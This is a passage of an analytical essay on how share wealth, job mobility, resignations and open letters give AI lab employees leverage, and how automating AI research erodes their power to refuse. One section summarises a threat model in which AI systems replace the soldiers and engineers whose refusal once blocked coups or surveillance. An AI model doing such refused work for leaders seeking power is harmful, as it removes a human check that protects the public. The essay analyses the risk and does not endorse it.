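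Shareholders can also give shares away and keep the power to vote them. Amodei has placed 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them under proxy agreements.

The best evidence that money helps people dissent comes from those who stayed in their jobs. One OpenAI research engineer gave at least $428,000 to political causes that the company's president opposed, and could hardly have done so on a modest salary. Such wealth helps employees voice disagreement as well as quit. They can also use it to support their leaders' positions, as some Anthropic employees did when they funded the same side as their chief executive.

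Departures are hard to interpret because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many people resign after a share sale, and a newly rich engineer may leave to rest or to start a company. Some people also dissent before they are rich. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit papers said it could cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew the threat and let him keep them.

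OpenAI's two-year rule would allow a fairer test of whether wealth frees people to dissent than any single case. Staff who received shares just over two years before the October 2025 sale could sell them, while colleagues who joined a few months later could not. The two groups were otherwise much alike. If wealth does free people to dissent, those who could sell should have signed more open letters and resigned in protest more often in the following year.

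## Where bargaining power comes from and how automation changes it

Bargaining power is the ability to hurt the other side by refusing to agree, and to withstand one's own losses until the dispute ends. An engineer with savings and another job offer can object and hold out for a long time, but a lab can ignore the objection if it loses nothing by doing so. The engineer's power therefore also depends on how badly the lab needs their work.

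### Power from position and power from organisation

Wright separated structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties and other organisations. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver divided structural power into marketplace power and workplace power. Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce, when unemployment is low or when they can live on other income. They have workplace power when stopping their own work would also stop much of the work around them, as when a few people on an assembly line idle a whole car factory.

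A research scientist with offers from three labs has marketplace power, and so does a researcher with $20 million who no longer needs a job. A research engineer who keeps a training run going has workplace power, because tens of thousands of chips depend on their work. AI engineers have much less associational power, since few belong to a union.

Silver found that employers often respond to powerful workers by moving production elsewhere or changing the technology. AI engineers are building the systems that could take over their own work, unlike car workers, who did not usually design the robots that replaced them.

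### Belfield's explanation of early AI activism

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with this remark and asks why campaigns by AI researchers succeeded between 2013 and 2019, and whether they would continue to. The study's "AI community" includes academics, students and campaigners as well as company staff.

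One of the campaigns was a boycott in April 2018, when 50 researchers pledged not to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The researchers gave up little by boycotting KAIST, while KAIST risked losing many foreign collaborators.

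Belfield's first framework treats the researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. The nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences are a standard example. Belfield takes five conditions for such a community's success from the political scientist Mai'a Cross.

| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
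| --- | --- | --- |
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though the novelty would fade | Met: AI rules now attract tens of millions of dollars in campaign money |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met in companies and governments | Met for senior researchers, less clear for the many new staff |
| The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals suit existing institutions | Mostly met, but with no data on the human cost of autonomous weapons | Mixed: measurement has improved, but labs keep much of the best data secret |
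| The experts step in early or on technical details | Met, but the window might be shrinking | Weaker: laws exist and large donors have taken sides |
| The experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Met on taking AI's effects seriously, doubtful on military work | Credible, but divided over military work and how fast to proceed |

The second framework treats researchers as workers who bargain with an employer. Belfield takes the definition of bargaining power and another five conditions from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who study labour relations. These conditions matter more in a dispute inside a lab, where the founders are often experts too and the staff gain little advantage from their knowledge.

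The first source of bargaining power is the kind of product a company sells. Belfield argued that online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot keep selling from stock during a dispute, and that consumer companies fear bad publicity more than firms with a few large clients do. Frontier labs still have to keep their services running, but AI now does some of the maintenance. Anthropic also sells heavily through cloud marketplaces, where many customers are businesses that probably care less about a staff protest than the public does.

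Employers had the advantage in bargaining in 2020 because few tech workers had unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. Employers still have the advantage, and large grants of unvested shares have also made it more expensive for workers to leave.

Belfield's third condition, the technology of production, has changed the most. AI companies needed highly skilled people who were hard to replace, and they could not keep operating with only a few staff. Belfield thought this might change a little if companies did less research and more routine implementation, but did not discuss the possibility that AI would do the research.

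Bargaining power also depends on economic conditions, mainly the supply of researchers and the demand for them. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield expected supply to grow as more students finished their doctorates, but could not tell whether demand would grow faster. The size of OpenAI's share grants in 2025 suggests that demand did grow faster, at least for the people frontier labs want.

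The remaining condition is commitment to collective action. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. But Belfield also asked whether newcomers would share the culture of researchers who had spent years at the same small conferences, a question that is more pressing now that most of Anthropic's staff are new.

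Belfield concluded that the campaigns' success depended on a coherent shared culture and on the scarcity of talent. That is plausible, but the study illustrates its two frameworks more than it tests them. It concentrates on prominent campaigns, several of them successful, and does not compare them systematically with failures. By 2026 it is less clear that the culture is still shared and coherent, and the value of scarce talent depends on how much of the work AI can do.

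### How many researchers can stop a project

In an appendix, Belfield describes American work on military AI as a game with three veto players: the government, company managers and company employees. All three must agree before anything changes. Vetoes are more likely to hold when there are more players, when they want different things and when each is united. But employees can veto a project only if enough of them refuse.

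Suppose a project has n researchers and needs at least m of them. If k refuse, n − k are left, and the project stops when that number falls below m. The smallest group that can stop it is:

k = n − m + 1

If a lab has 100 researchers and a project needs 80 of them, any 21 can stop the project by refusing to work on it. If AI takes over enough of the work that the project needs only 30 people, 71 would have to refuse.

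When objectors are a minority, the change is even larger than it looks. Suppose each of the 100 researchers has a 30% chance of refusing and decides independently of the others. The chance that at least 21 refuse is about 98%, while the chance that at least 71 refuse is practically zero. Even if each had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of at least 71 refusals would be only about 1 in 60,000.

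Colleagues don't really decide independently. An organiser might persuade 71 people to act together when they would never all have acted on their own, so staff need more associational power as automation reduces their structural power. But automation may also make organising harder. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that work used to run on small favours between colleagues, and that each request to Claude instead is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

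The lab's staffing decisions also affect how many refusals it would take to stop the project. If the lab cut the team to 40 and still needed 30, 11 people, about a quarter of the team, could stop it. A lab that wants protection from refusals should therefore keep more researchers than it needs or be able to hire new ones quickly.

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable. If only one person understands a vital part of the training system, that person can stop the project alone, whatever the values of n and m.

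### How much AI research AI already does

The most cautious account, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. According to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the lab counted a change as fully autonomous only if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. A change written entirely by AI could therefore still count as human-steered if an engineer had corrected it a few times. The 88% figure doesn't measure how many people the lab needed.

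A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though the term often refers to AI that builds its own successor without people. His narrower meaning is easier to reconcile with the October finding.

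According to Huxiu, AI writes between 80% and 90% of the code at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

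Anthropic also tested how well Claude does research by giving a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

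Choosing what to do next is closer to what senior researchers are paid for. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64% with the best model of April 2026. The test shows that Claude is improving, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

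The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

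Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Part of a model's improvement comes from more chips, so the algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

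speed of improvement = √(labour × computing)

If computing stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve.

The same formula can estimate the effect of a refusal to work, which depends on how AI adds to the labour. Cotra compares AI's effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. If AI multiplies people's work like this, losing half the researchers halves the labour, and improvement slows to √0.5, or 71%, of its former speed. If AI agents instead do nine tenths of the labour by themselves, losing half the researchers removes only 5% of it, and improvement slows to √0.95, or 97%, of its former speed. If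 all the researchers left, improvement would stop in the first case and slow by about 5% in the second.

Anthropic seems to be between these cases. Its agents can run many experiments alone, but people still decide which problems are worth the chips.

### Refusing on other people's behalf

The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Canadian parliamentarians that he had asked engineers at an AI company what they would do once they had succeeded and no longer had jobs. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, some expected to spend all day accepting the AI's suggestions, and others looked forward to a holiday. "No one has really thought this through," Duvenaud said. He was recalling only a few conversations, and an engineer with valuable vested shares may have less reason to worry than the answers suggest. Still, people who don't expect to lose their bargaining power are unlikely to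 hurry to use it.

When engineers lose bargaining power, other people may lose protection too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is mainly about how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that need. The same reasoning applies inside a lab. Suppose a company's leaders want a tool for spying on political opponents. Engineers who refuse to build it protect those opponents only if the leaders can't get it built without them. Once AI can build it, engineers can still refuse to take part, but their refusal won't prevent the spying.

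The argument assumes that AI will do work the engineers would refuse. Developers could train a model to refuse it too, and Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind. For now, engineers are among the people who have to write those safeguards and keep the leaders from removing them. They may have more influence now, by shaping what future systems will refuse, than they will have later by refusing work themselves.

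A different objection is that automation could make the remaining researchers harder to replace. Anthropic expects that if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each person will direct far more work. One person's mistake or absence would then affect everything their agents were doing. Code reviewers could also become a bottleneck, because Claude can write code faster than they can read it. In Silver's terms, a small group of senior researchers and reviewers would gain workplace power while most of their colleagues lost it.

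This seems right for the next stage of automation, but it would not restore the bargaining power of AI engineers as a whole. A lab can more easily give large share grants to 30 people than to 3,000, and the few who remain are likely to be managers or founders already. Anthropic's co-founders include researchers who could do some of the directing themselves. The group may also not stay essential for long. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a curve is a weak way to predict when a machine will acquire judgement, but even if it takes a few years longer, that is short compared with a career.

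### Who pays for the computing

Replacing researchers with AI requires chips, so the decision is partly financial. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment cost about $22.50 an hour. A senior software engineer paid $400,000 for a 2,000-hour year costs about $200 an hour, excluding shares. At that rate, two people working for a week would cost roughly $16,000, close to the total cost of the agents' work, which produced a much better result.

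AI agents compare less favourably with people on other tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an attempt to measure how much one can spend on agents before people become the better value. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the agents' early results were underwhelming, although newer models may do better. Researchers keep some protection from replacement where agents remain expensive.

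Whoever pays for a lab's chips decides how far it takes AI development. At Google and Meta, the founders ultimately make that decision. Anthropic depends on investors and on cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which can decline to supply more computing power. Engineers who leave to start a rival lab need the same kind of backing, so as computing gets more expensive, even their ability to leave depends partly on people with capital.

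Expensive computing also helps engineers in one way, because idle chips waste money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on computing and $525 million on personnel. Suppose a third of that computing was for research and would be wasted if researchers stopped work. A month's stoppage would then waste about $500 million, not counting the harm from falling behind rivals, so the owners might pay every employee an extra month's salary to avoid it. Alfred Marshall noticed that employers resist higher wages less when wages are a small part of their costs.

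The same threat would not win a three-month pause in research, because the pause would waste three times as much computing as the stoppage. As computing becomes a larger part of a lab's costs, its engineers should find it easier to win more pay and harder to win a delay. If agents can keep the chips busy during a stoppage, the engineers may win neither.

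## Leaving: what talent mobility changes

A researcher who thinks their lab is making a mistake can stay and argue, or take a job elsewhere. Hirschman compared these responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. The railways ran badly for years even though lorries competed with them for freight, and economists expected competition to make a company improve. Hirschman argued that the lorries gave the most demanding customers, who would have complained the loudest, somewhere else to go. The railways could rely on public money, so they hardly missed the business.

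Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to leave. It can also strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could be at a rival next week. But that threat ends once the person leaves, and the critic can no longer argue from inside. Hirschman used "loyalty" for the attachment that makes people put off leaving. Some loyalty gives voice time to work, but a manager can easily ignore someone who will clearly never leave.

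Hirschman later described a case in which exit and voice grew together. In 1989, thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary, and their departure encouraged many who stayed to join demonstrations. A resignation letter could have a similar effect at a lab by showing people with unspoken doubts that others share them.

### The law on changing jobs

A non-compete agreement is a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California courts refuse to enforce nearly all of them under an 1872 law, and since 2024 it has been illegal for employers there to include one in an employment contract. An OpenAI engineer there can quit and start at Anthropic the next day, but can't take trade secrets along. The economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in California changed employers more often than those in other states'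 computer clusters. Californians in other industries did not change employers unusually often, so the law is probably only part of the explanation.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes for some of its British staff, with terms of six months for some people working on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used such agreements selectively. DeepMind kept paying staff during these periods, but a year away can leave an AI researcher badly out of date. A rival that has to wait a year for a researcher will also offer them less.

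### Agreements not to recruit

Between about 2005 and 2009, several technology companies secretly promised not to recruit each other's staff. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had them with Intel and Intuit. An engineer who never hears from a rival's recruiter may not find out what other companies would pay them, and their employer has less reason to raise their pay.

Emails that later became public show top executives enforcing these promises. In 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, passed the complaint on, and a colleague replied that the company would dismiss the recruiter within the hour.

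The US Department of Justice sued six of the companies in 2010 and settled without a fine. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm paid $20 million. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected that as too low and approved a $415 million settlement in 2015. The settlements totaled $435 million, or about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. The employees' own expert had estimated their losses at roughly $3 billion, about seven times as much. The companies denied breaking the law, and the case never went to trial.

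This is the clearest known case of owners acting together against engineers' pay. Apple and Google kept to their agreement even as they became rivals in smartphones. In Sørensen's terms, the companies were keeping a rent that competition for scarce engineers would have given to the engineers.

The arrangement was fragile because any large employer could stay out of it. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in a court statement that in 2008 she had declined to limit Facebook's hiring from Google. Google was losing people to Facebook by late 2010, when Google raised all its salaries by 10%.

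### Offers and departures since 2025

Meta did more than any other lab to push up pay in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached many researchers to recruit them for a new superintelligence group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people received offers on that scale. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher.

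Amodei said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues Meta had not approached. The policy may well be fair, but it also saved Anthropic's owners a lot of money.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 how many of each lab's recruits were still there after two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

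| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Google DeepMind does well on retention but badly on hires per departure, partly because hires per departure depends on growth. If two labs of the same size each lose 5 people, they lose the same share of their staff, but a lab that hires 110 scores 22 and one that hires 10 scores 2. Zeki puts the yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for Google DeepMind. The retention figures are also older and predate June 2026, when John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI.

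Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including cash offers, the chance to own a rival's shares before it went public, and frustration that Google was behind. Zeki's researchers also mention stricter rules on publishing, such as a six-month embargo on some papers. Google could address most of these complaints by paying more or relaxing the embargo, without giving its researchers any say over what it builds.

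Sixty percent of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Their moves probably raised researchers' pay, and Google lost some good people. But the moves did not shrink the frontier AI workforce, and most of the people who moved still worked for owners who could outvote them.

### Labs founded by leavers

An engineer can escape this position by founding a lab. Anthropic is the most successful example. Its seven co-founders left OpenAI and now hold the deciding vote on most shareholder matters at a company worth over a trillion dollars. Founding Anthropic made them owners, but it also created jobs for thousands of people, most of whom now relate to the co-founders much as the co-founders once related to OpenAI's leaders.

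Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following April, before it had a product. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, but Sutskever refused, and Meta then hired Gross. No researcher at Meta or Google could have refused a sale of their own lab. But Sutskever had also co-founded OpenAI, so he was hardly an ordinary engineer even before he started Safe Superintelligence.

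Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines in 2025 with co-founders who owned shares but could not outvote her. The company raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Press reports said that Murati's vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta within a year, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

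People who left DeepMind have founded labs too. David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, started Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 22% of the company. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Dean told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Investors may become less willing to accept such decisions once they have paid for a lab's chips.

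A few engineers, nearly all of them already senior, have become owners by founding labs. The labs they left lost some of the people whose objections would have been hardest to ignore.

### Resignations in protest

Some people who left AI labs in 2026 said they did so because of what their lab was building or selling. In February, the research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week, saying it was hard to "truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma gave no specific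 reason.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving AI, and that both cared more about beating competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company replied immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

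Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, which is fairly good evidence of conviction. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had criticised OpenAI just as strongly. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, so his resignation is evidence about incentives and not about misconduct.

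According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, so two people at the same lab could agree about the danger and still make opposite decisions about their jobs.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was more critical of how his lab already worked. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this was now too risky. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing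 systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. There is no sign that Robinson's departure caused this, but the decision is slight evidence against his picture of a company rushing from one launch to the next.

### Leaving Google over military work

The best-known protest resignations at Google were about military work. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had left over the April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI. Some worked outside Google DeepMind, including René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security (TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

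Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she urged colleagues to "stay human" in her parting letter.

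While still employed, Liguori said Google had answered worried staff by telling them to trust its leaders, an answer she called "very broad" (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that her departure led the company to consider amending the lifelong non-disparagement clauses she had made public. Amending them would give staff more freedom to criticise the military contracts but would not change the contracts themselves.

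Before leaving DeepMind, Turner tried to use the threat of exit. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he recalls thinking that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might change course to keep one person it could not replace. He chose Jeff Dean, who in 2018 had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a legal brief backing Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. Turner also asked Dean to use his position to stop Google's deal, but doubts that Dean did.

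Google signed without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, defended the company's position by saying its principles had not changed and it needed to work with governments. Turner points out that Hassabis had co-written the 2025 announcement that removed the ban on weapons work from those principles. Dean left in August but did not publicly link his departure to the Pentagon. It seems that none of Google's researchers threatened to leave over the agreement, so their strongest threat remains untested.

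### The arguments for leaving and staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Others had been making the case for years. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) argues that methods for inspecting a model also help a lab turn it into a product, and that managers can move safety researchers to work they never agreed to do. Ellen adds that a visible safety team helps the lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians. If Ellen is right, employees who worry about safety can strengthen the lab's owners simply by working there.

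The careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that a job at a lab can be the best step for some people, even outside safety. Another commenter argued that if a safety researcher turns down a job, the lab will give it to someone less skilled and less worried. The commenter added that colleagues can easily dismiss warnings from safety staff, but less easily from an engineer who makes the models more capable. Ellen answers that people should not decide one at a time, because a whole community that stopped recommending lab jobs would send a public signal that no single refusal can.

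Hirschman considered a similar choice faced by American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Leaving does not protect anyone from a public harm, so a critic has a reason to stay and limit it. But the worse things get, the more necessary the critic feels, and the right moment to resign may never come. Colleagues also learn to expect the critic's objections and discount them. Turner makes much the same complaint about DeepMind. If employees with a "seat at the table" could not get a single binding restriction into the Pentagon deal, he sees no reason to expect them to get one later.

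### What happens when the lab replaces the leavers

The argument for staying depends on who takes the empty jobs. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 30 are seriously worried about what it is doing. Fifteen of the worried researchers leave, and the lab replaces them from a pool in which 10% are worried:

worried share = (30 − 15 + 0.10 × 15) ÷ 100 = 16.5%

The departures cut the worried share almost in half. In the earlier example of a project that needs 80 of a lab's 100 researchers, any 21 could stop it. The original 30 worried researchers could have done that, but the 16 or 17 at the lab after the replacement could not.

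Even if 30% of recruits were worried, the share of worried staff would still fall to 19.5%. People might lose their concerns by staying, but 90% of the 15 who left would have had to stop worrying, if they had stayed, for the lab to have no more worried staff with them than with their replacements.

Resignations could instead raise the worried share if they persuade enough of the researchers who stay. If they convinced 14 of the 70 unworried researchers, or a fifth, the worried share would be 30.5%, slightly higher than before the resignations. This would follow the East German pattern. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, but they may have been worried already.

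Slow hiring would put the people who stay in a much stronger position, if only for a few months. Until the lab replaces the 15 who left, it has 85 researchers for a project that needs 80, so any 6 can stop it. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that their skills are hard to replace and that the company worries a great deal about losing people. Automation would remove most of this advantage.

Growth could matter more than any of these. Anthropic's staff grew about 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the lab in the example grew that much by hiring from the same pool, the worried share of its staff would fall to about 13.5% even if nobody left, and to about 11% if the 15 left. Those who choose new hires would have more influence over the lab's outlook than those deciding whether to resign.

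The example also assumes that worried staff make a lab safer. If Ellen is right that they mostly help the lab recruit and reassure politicians, having a lower share of them would be an improvement, and the 15 might do more good working for a regulator.

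## Employee letters: what was asked and what followed

Staff who stay at a lab can object together, and an open letter is the easiest way to do it. Signing one is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the letter reaches the press and people at other labs as well as the chief executive. A long list of names doesn't by itself show that staff and owners want different things, or that staff have power over owners, though commentators tend to treat it as proof of one or the other.

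A letter can be evidence of diverging interests only if the owners oppose what it asks for. Even then, the signers may be acting on moral conviction, like the researcher in the weapons example, rather than for their own gain. A letter is evidence of the signers' power only if someone changes course because of it and does not reverse the change once the signers have moved on.

The number of signatures also means little without the number of people who could have signed. Sales staff and recruiters could sign most of these letters, so to judge the count fairly, we have to compare it with the whole workforce, not just AI engineers.

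### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Google supplied software and expertise, and most of its staff learned about the work only in early 2018. Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

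Reported signature counts for the letter range from 3,100 to more than 4,000, mainly because they were taken on different dates. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when the New York Times published it in early April 2018, and about 4,000 by the middle of May. Alphabet had roughly 85,000 employees at the time, so the later figure is about 4.7% of the workforce. About a dozen people also resigned.

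Google's leaders opposed the request at first. They said the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. That is less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue, so the money gave them only a modest reason to resist. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which included a promise not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

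The signers got only part of what they asked for. Google completed the contract instead of cancelling it, and Pichai said the company would keep working with armed forces in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Still, Google's leaders gave up work they had defended and committed to a rule they had not planned to adopt.

The weapons pledge stood for almost seven years, until Google removed it on 4 February 2025, citing global competition to lead in AI. The employees who signed the 2018 letter had won a promise but no right to block changes to it, since Google's leaders wrote the principles and could rewrite them without asking staff. Many of the signers had probably left by then.

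### "We Will Not Be Divided"

A year later, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop the exceptions and threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain.

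Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to put aside their rivalry with Anthropic and refuse the same terms. Several hundred people had signed by the deadline, and nearly 900 had signed a few days later. About 800 worked at Google (0.4% of Alphabet's staff) and about 100 at OpenAI (roughly 2% of its staff).

The organisers wanted to spread information as well as protest. Suppose a government tells each of three labs that the other two are about to accept its terms. A lab that believes this expects that refusing would lose it the contract and prevent nothing. All three may accept, even though each would have refused if it had known the others would refuse too. By signing in public, staff at Google and OpenAI hoped to show people at every lab that they would not be objecting alone.

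The plan's weakness was that engineers do not sign the contracts. To hold out, a lab needs to know what its rival's chief executive will do, and a list of the rival's employees is only a rough guide to that. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's two limits. On the night of the deadline, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

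OpenAI said its contract protected the same two limits, but critics replied that the contract mostly relied on existing law. After users and staff complained, the company added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The staff may have helped, but OpenAI was also losing customers over the deal, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed to the change. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but its owners had made that decision before anyone at Google or OpenAI signed a letter.

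### Google's classified work

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google's staff could not see what the military did with a model on a classified network, so the company could not enforce any limit it had agreed to. The next day, news outlets reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose.

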